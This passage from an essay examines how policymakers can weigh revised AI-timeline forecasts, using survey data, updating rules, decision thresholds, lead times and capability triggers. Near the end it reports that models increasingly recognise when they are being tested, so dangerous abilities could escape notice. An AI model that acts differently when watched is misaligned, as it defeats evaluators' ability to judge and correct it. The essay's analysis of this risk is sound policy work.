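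The accuracy of earlier forecasts depends on the kind of milestone. Alexander's tables give both 2016 and 2022 forecasts for nine tasks that AI could do by early 2023. The 2016 medians were wrong by an average of 2.2 years and the 2022 medians by 5.7 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 respondents, who could hardly give a past date for tasks AI could already do. But they had six more years of evidence, and most of their forecasts were still less accurate than those from 2016. Only the forecast for Python improved.

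Forecasts for the hardest mathematical tasks, by contrast, moved a long way in the right direction between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The median date for matching the best Putnam entrants went from 2051 to 2027, and AI did it in 2025. The median for publishable theorems went from 2066 to 2037, which was still late but much closer.

The 2023 revision did not continue this improvement. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but Grace and colleagues estimate that the average wait for publishable theorems hardly changed, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 7.4 years longer to 7.2 years shorter). In the next survey wave, the unsolved-problem date moved later. Researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general but not about its progress in mathematics, one of the areas where it was about to advance fastest.

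Shorter-term forecasters seem to have learned more from recent events. The AI Digest median forecast for FrontierMath was closer to the actual result after o3 than before, and Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes. The superforecasters also revised their forecasts between 2025 and 2026 in the direction of the actual results. But each case rests on a few related questions from a period of fast progress, when almost any revision toward faster progress would have made a forecast more accurate.

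It is too early to know whether the HLMI revision was an improvement, and even the outcome will be weak evidence. If a forecaster moves from probability p to q, and q is correct, the expected improvement in the Brier score is (q − p)². Moving the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 35% to 50% would therefore improve the expected score by only 0.0225, from 0.2725 to 0.25. Luck affects the score on a single question far more than that. Reliably detecting an improvement of this size would take about 180 independent milestones with similar revisions, but ESPAI has 39 narrow tasks, many of which depend on the same advances.

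## Weighting a moving forecast in policy decisions

Policymakers often have to act while a forecast is still changing. Someone who planned around the 2022 forecast of HLMI by 2060 could respond to the 2023 forecast of 2047 by ignoring it, adopting it or choosing a year in between. The best choice depends on how reliable each estimate is, what other sources predict and whether the difference would change any decision.

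### How far to follow the newest wave

Engineers face the same problem when they track a moving object from imprecise readings, and they have a standard rule for it. They treat the old figure as an estimate with variance P and the new one as a reading with noise of variance R:

updated date = old date + K × (new date − old date), where K = P / (P + R).

If the two errors are independent, the updated date has an error variance of (1 − K)²P + K²R, which this value of K minimizes. Both surveys estimate the median year that unbiased, well-informed forecasters would give on today's evidence. P and R describe the uncertainty about that median, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

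If the two variances are equal, K is 0.5 and the updated date is 2060 − 6.5, or about 2053. Halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts R to a quarter of P, so K rises to 0.8 and the updated date becomes 2060 − 10.4, or about 2050. P should also be larger when a lot has happened since the old survey, as it had between 2022 and 2023.

A survey's published confidence interval is usually too narrow to use for R. Grace and colleagues explain that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people responded, not because respondents agreed more. The 17-year gap between question formats is a better guide to R. If the two formats are a sample of the many reasonable ways to ask the question, the standard deviation between formats is 17/√2, or about 12 years, and the error in their average is 12/√2, or about 8.5 years. This figure is very rough because it comes from only two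 formats. A policymaker who thought the old estimate was as uncertain as the new one would move their estimate to about 2053.

However, the rule assumes independent errors, and the two waves probably share some. AI Impacts used the same question formats both times, so any error that the wording causes should affect the 2060 and 2047 dates alike. If both dates are ten years too late, their average is too, and further waves of the same survey won't help. Averaging two independent estimates with errors of 8.5 years would reduce the error to 6 years, but a fully shared error would stay at 8.5.

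A shared error also cancels out when one wave is subtracted from the other, so an R based on 8.5 years is too large for comparing them. The remaining noise comes from differences between the waves, mainly in who happened to answer. The 95% interval for the shift in the fixed-probabilities format, 7.6 to 17.4 years, implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. Using 2.5 years for each date, and allowing another five for what the year's news could have justified, gives P = 2.5² + 5² ≈ 31 and R = 2.5² ≈ 6. K is then 0.83, and the updated date is about 2049. The policymaker should therefore follow most of the revision but still treat the new date as uncertain by at least 8.5 years. The larger R is better for comparing different surveys, such as ESPAI and Metaculus.

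Smoothing also causes a lag when the errors all run in one direction. If every wave gives a date v years earlier than the last, a policymaker who always gives the newest wave the same weight K ends up v(1 − K)/K years behind it. With v = 4, the lag is 4 years for K = 0.5 and 16 years for K = 0.2. Most of the AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that can already be scored were too cautious, so heavy smoothing would have prolonged the error.

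If several new forecasts in a row fall on the same side of the current estimate, the rule's assumptions may not hold. Under those assumptions, each new forecast is equally likely to fall on either side, so five in a row on the same side would happen by chance only one time in sixteen. After such a run, the policymaker should increase P or forecast the trend itself. ESPAI waves are too rare for this check, but it could work for a source that publishes several times a year.

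The same rule works for probabilities, which are easier to use in decisions. The 2022 and 2023 medians correspond to roughly 17% and 25% chances of HLMI within ten years, and weighting them equally gives 21%.

### Combining forecasts from several sources

80,000 Hours compares five groups by the year in which each gives AGI a 25% chance of having arrived.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Milestone |
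|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | No clear definition |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic skills |
| Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters | 2023 | about 2029 | Same as Metaculus |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Every task, better than humans |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus |

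The average of these years is 2032, but it isn't a forecast of any particular milestone. A policymaker should first decide which event matters for the policy and by what date, then use only forecasts that can be converted to that question. The age of a forecast matters too. The Metaculus forecasters and the XPT superforecasters used the same definition, but their dates are 20 years apart, partly because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

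The next step is to give more weight to groups that have forecast similar questions more accurately. The XPT's AI experts did better than its superforecasters on four short-term AI questions, so their forecasts of benchmark scores over the next few years deserve somewhat more weight. That record is only weak evidence that they can predict how quickly companies will replace workers with AI.

The exact weights given to different groups of forecasters often matter less than the disagreement between the groups. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked for the chance that, before 2029, two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by how much computing power the improvement would otherwise have required. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.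 Averaging the medians with equal weights gives 14%, and giving the experts double weight gives 16%. The two averages differ by two percentage points, while the groups differ by 12, so a briefing should report both medians.

A briefing should also show how widely each forecaster's own probabilities are spread across possible dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared for arrival at any other time, which had a combined probability of 65%. Ord suggests combining several such forecasts by averaging their probabilities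 for each period, as ESPAI does.

Adding more forecasters helps less when they make the same mistakes. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

Overlap between AI forecasts is easy to see when they share a forecaster. Eli Lifland helps lead Samotsvety and also forecasts for the AI Futures Project, so those two sources aren't fully independent. Shared data is harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, and the AI Futures Project both rely partly on METR's time horizons for their projections. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses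 the same time horizons as evidence that progress is speeding up. If METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in a real workplace, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters can also influence one another through published results. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that later forecasters may start from the XPT's medians and make only small adjustments. Estimates could then converge without new evidence. A simple precaution is to group forecasts that share authors, data or a starting point, and count each group as one forecast.

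### Whether the revision changes the decision

A policymaker doesn't always need to settle on a probability. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not an event happens, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If the event has probability p, the measure avoids an average loss of p × L. It is worth adopting when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would avoid $10 billion of losses if HLMI arrived within ten years. The threshold is then 10%. Both 17% and 25% are above that, so the government should go ahead under either forecast, and the 13-year revision doesn't change the decision. If the programme cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and the government should reject it at 17% but adopt it at 25%. The equally weighted figure of 21% would narrowly justify adopting it.

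When the probability is close to the threshold, choosing wrongly costs little on average. If the true probability is 17%, the $2 billion programme avoids $1.7 billion of losses on average, so adopting it wastes $0.3 billion. If the true probability is 25%, rejecting it gives up a net $0.5 billion. The estimates of C and L could easily be wrong by more than that, so the government may learn more from checking them than from refining the forecast.

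The rule treats every dollar of loss alike, so a government that particularly wants to avoid very large losses should act at a lower probability. The rule also requires p to be the probability of the event the measure addresses. AI could displace many workers long before HLMI, so a programme for displaced workers needs a different forecast.

### Lead time and the value of waiting

A measure that takes four years to prepare gives no protection during those years. If the yearly chance is constant, the 2023 median implies a 25% chance of HLMI within ten years, but only a 14% chance that it arrives in years five to ten. Under the 2022 median, the chance of arrival in years five to ten is 10%. With that delay included, the $2 billion programme no longer reaches its threshold under either forecast.

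An earlier forecast date doesn't always strengthen the case for a slow project. If the median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were only one year, it would probably arrive before the project was ready, and the chance of it arriving afterwards would be 6%.

Long lead times are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a chip factory usually takes three to five years to build. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, counting from planning to some time after publication. He gives roughly a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book would probably still be in time. He defines transformative AI as systems that double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if their goals conflicted with ours.

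Lead time also affects which revision matters. A government that wants to be ready before the chance of HLMI exceeds 10% should look at the 10% date, which moved only from 2029 to 2027. If preparation takes four years, the latest starting date would have moved from 2025 to 2023. This shift is much smaller than the 13-year shift in the 50% date, but it would have meant starting at once.

The decision also depends on whether the government can change course later. Suppose it can sign a $2 billion contract that it cannot cancel. At a probability of 25%, the contract is worth 0.25 × 10 − 2 = $0.5 billion on average. Suppose also that a major test of AI's abilities is due within a year, and is equally likely to raise the probability to 40% or lower it to 10%. If the government waits and signs only if the probability rises, it gains an average of 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 2) = $1 billion. At a 2.8% yearly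 chance of HLMI, the extra year without protection costs up to $0.28 billion. That leaves a gain of at least $0.72 billion, so waiting is better than signing now. Signing now could be better if the chance of HLMI in that year were above 5%.

A staged commitment may be better than either option. If the first year's work costs only $0.2 billion, the government can start it now and decide on the rest after the test. The programme will still finish on time if it goes ahead. Half the time the government will cancel it and lose the $0.2 billion, which reduces the average gain by $0.1 billion, from $1 billion to $0.9 billion. These amounts are invented, but staging often works well when the early steps are cheap and useful evidence is due soon.

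Waiting helps only if that evidence arrives in time to act on. Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI timelines will probably last until the events arrive, when only hasty measures will be possible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A government that needs two years to pass a law cannot count on reacting within a few months. If it decides to wait, it should specify what evidence it is waiting for, when it expects it and what it will do in response.

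### The dispute over using forecasts in policy

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI are not, and that governments should not base policy on them.

"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Insurers have records of many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones and the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable records or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters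 put it close to zero. Averaging the answers doesn't correct a bias that most forecasters share.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary scores hardly penalise people for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by Brier score.

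They also object on grounds of democratic legitimacy. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the release of open AI models, for example, would have to justify doing so to everyone who benefits from them.

Under the threshold rule, the XPT experts' median extinction risk of 3% favours adopting a measure with a threshold of 1%, but the superforecasters' median of 0.38% favours doing nothing, so the forecasts alone cannot settle the decision.

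Narayanan and Kapoor are more positive about forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record. They mainly object that the milestones are often defined too weakly. They agree with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but consider it almost useless for policy because the question defines parity by exam results.

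HLMI lies somewhere between these cases, because it has no close precedent but its forecasters have a record on nearer milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only researchers' combined numbers. Their objection applies to a headline that gives only the year 2047, but less to forecasts with published reasoning, such as those of the AI Futures Project.

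The usual reply is that doing nothing also assumes a forecast. A government that rejects a $1 billion measure that would prevent $10 billion of losses is acting as if the probability of those losses were below 10%, even if it never wrote down a number. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay also claims.

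Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is unequal, because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify it. This principle is reasonable, but it applies much more strongly to a ban than to paying for better tests of AI models. The reply shows that a government can't avoid making some assumption about the future, but not which probability to use or how much evidence a democracy should require before it restricts people.

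Another commenter pointed out that a policy decision depends on how much a measure would change the risk, which a single probability of disaster doesn't measure. This problem affects both sides. The threshold rule accounts for it in L, the loss the measure would avoid. Developers already work on making AI controllable because customers want it, so it's hard to say how large the risk would be without new policy.

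Ord thinks the same uncertainty is a reason to prepare. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. In an interview with Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with the example of a plane that 30% of experts think will explode.

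A calculation supports this argument when the median is far away. Suppose the median wait for HLMI is 24 years. If forecasters are confident to within a few years (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years), the chance of HLMI within ten years is about 0.3%. If they instead assume the same chance every year, with the same median, it is 25%. When the median falls within the planning period, more uncertainty lowers the chance of HLMI in that period, because a late arrival becomes more likely. Forecasters also need some reason for a wide range, since knowing nothing about alien landings doesn't make the chance of one next year 20%.

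Ord therefore recommends that governments prepare somewhat more for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. He also warns against preparing only for that case. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies and politicians may be in charge, so plans tailored to today's leaders could be useless. Slow work such as training researchers or founding organisations could have produced results by then.

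### Policies that depend less on dates

Ord disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but all three agree that policies should work across a range of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want measures that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who questioned their confidence added that the measures should also help if the risk is high.

Policymakers can tie a measure to what AI can do instead of to a date. The measure then takes effect early if progress is fast, and if progress is slow, it doesn't burden anyone for years before it is needed.

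AI companies already do something similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They could act without forecasting when AI would become dangerous in this way or waiting for proof that it had. Twelve companies also published or updated their plans for managing such risks that year, according to the report, though most of these commitments are voluntary.

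In a more recent example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal limit on how fast AI can help build its successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. The wait would begin whenever such a model appeared, whether in 2027 or 2035. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company.

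In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also define pacing in terms of capability, as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, create AI above a specified level. They call their proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them.

Choosing a capability that would change people's minds is hard. In the METR survey, participants said how they would revise their forecasts if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median chance of much faster AI progress rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%, leaving a gap of only 2.5 percentage points. Participants would have learned little from a similar result on day-long tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. Month-long projects therefore look like a good trigger, although only 18 people took part in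 the survey.

Even if forecasters agreed on how fast AI will progress, they would still disagree about how dangerous it is. The experts' median forecast was over 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, including a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and assuming much faster AI progress did not close the gap. A capability trigger can determine when a measure takes effect, but people still have to agree on whether they want the measure.

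A trigger also needs a safety margin, because governments and companies take time to respond. Suppose the concern is AI that can complete a month-long project, or about 167 working hours, and a response takes a year. The UN panel cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during the response, so the trigger should be about 21 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be about 51 hours. The policymaker still needs a forecast, but only for the next year, and forecasts that short can be checked against results.

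Tests can make a system look more or less capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which could set off a trigger too early. It also reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Some abilities may appear so suddenly that the safety margin is too small. A trigger should therefore use several kinds of evidence, including how people use AI at work, and an outside body should be able to check the results.

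### How official reports present disagreement about timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four scenarios for 2030 instead of giving one date. In these scenarios, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or exceeds humans at cognitive work. The report calls all four plausible and finds "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

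Each scenario has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting much faster after about 1960, for example, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. Policymakers can check how a proposed law would perform in each scenario, and the report calls this kind of contingency planning essential.

The scenarios in this approach have no probabilities, so a minister could choose the most convenient one, which is the mistake Ord warns against. Readers also need to revise the likelihood of each scenario as evidence comes in. The report, published in February 2026, cites a median forecast that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath problems by 2030. By September 2026, the best score was already 94%, which makes an early stall less likely, at least in mathematics.

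The UN panel gives no dates for its short, medium and long term. It expects larger models and early AI agents in the short term, and systems that improve themselves in the long term. Leaving out dates avoids false precision, but a government that needs four years to prepare can't tell from the forecast when to start.

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose ineffective or harmful policies, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Neither claims to resolve it. Both would be more useful if they gave a range of probabilities for each scenario and explained which results would change those probabilities.

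### A checklist for reading a new forecast

On 19 November 2026, Croxton's article carried the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The words "may" and "as soon as" are compatible with a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The 2023 ESPAI survey could have produced a similar headline about HLMI in 2027, a year to which it gave only a 10% chance. Before using a headline like this, a policymaker should ask:

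1. What exactly is the milestone? Does it mean that AI could do the work, or that people are using it to do so?
2. Is the date a median, an average or the earliest plausible year? What are the years for a 10% and a 90% chance?
3. Does the forecast assume anything, such as no major disruption or no deliberate slowdown?
4. What did the same source predict last time, using the same method? How much did the probability for one fixed year change?
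5. Did the organisers change the wording, the answer format or the order of the questions?
6. Did the same people answer? If not, how did the groups differ?
7. What new evidence do the forecasters give, and does it bear on this milestone?
8. How accurate were they on similar questions whose deadlines have passed?
9. Which other forecasts use the same data or come from the same people?
10. What decision depends on the forecast? Are the old and new probabilities on opposite sides of its threshold, C / L?
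11. How long would the measure take to prepare, and could the government reverse it?
12. Is useful evidence due soon, and could a cheap first step or a capability trigger replace a bet on the date?
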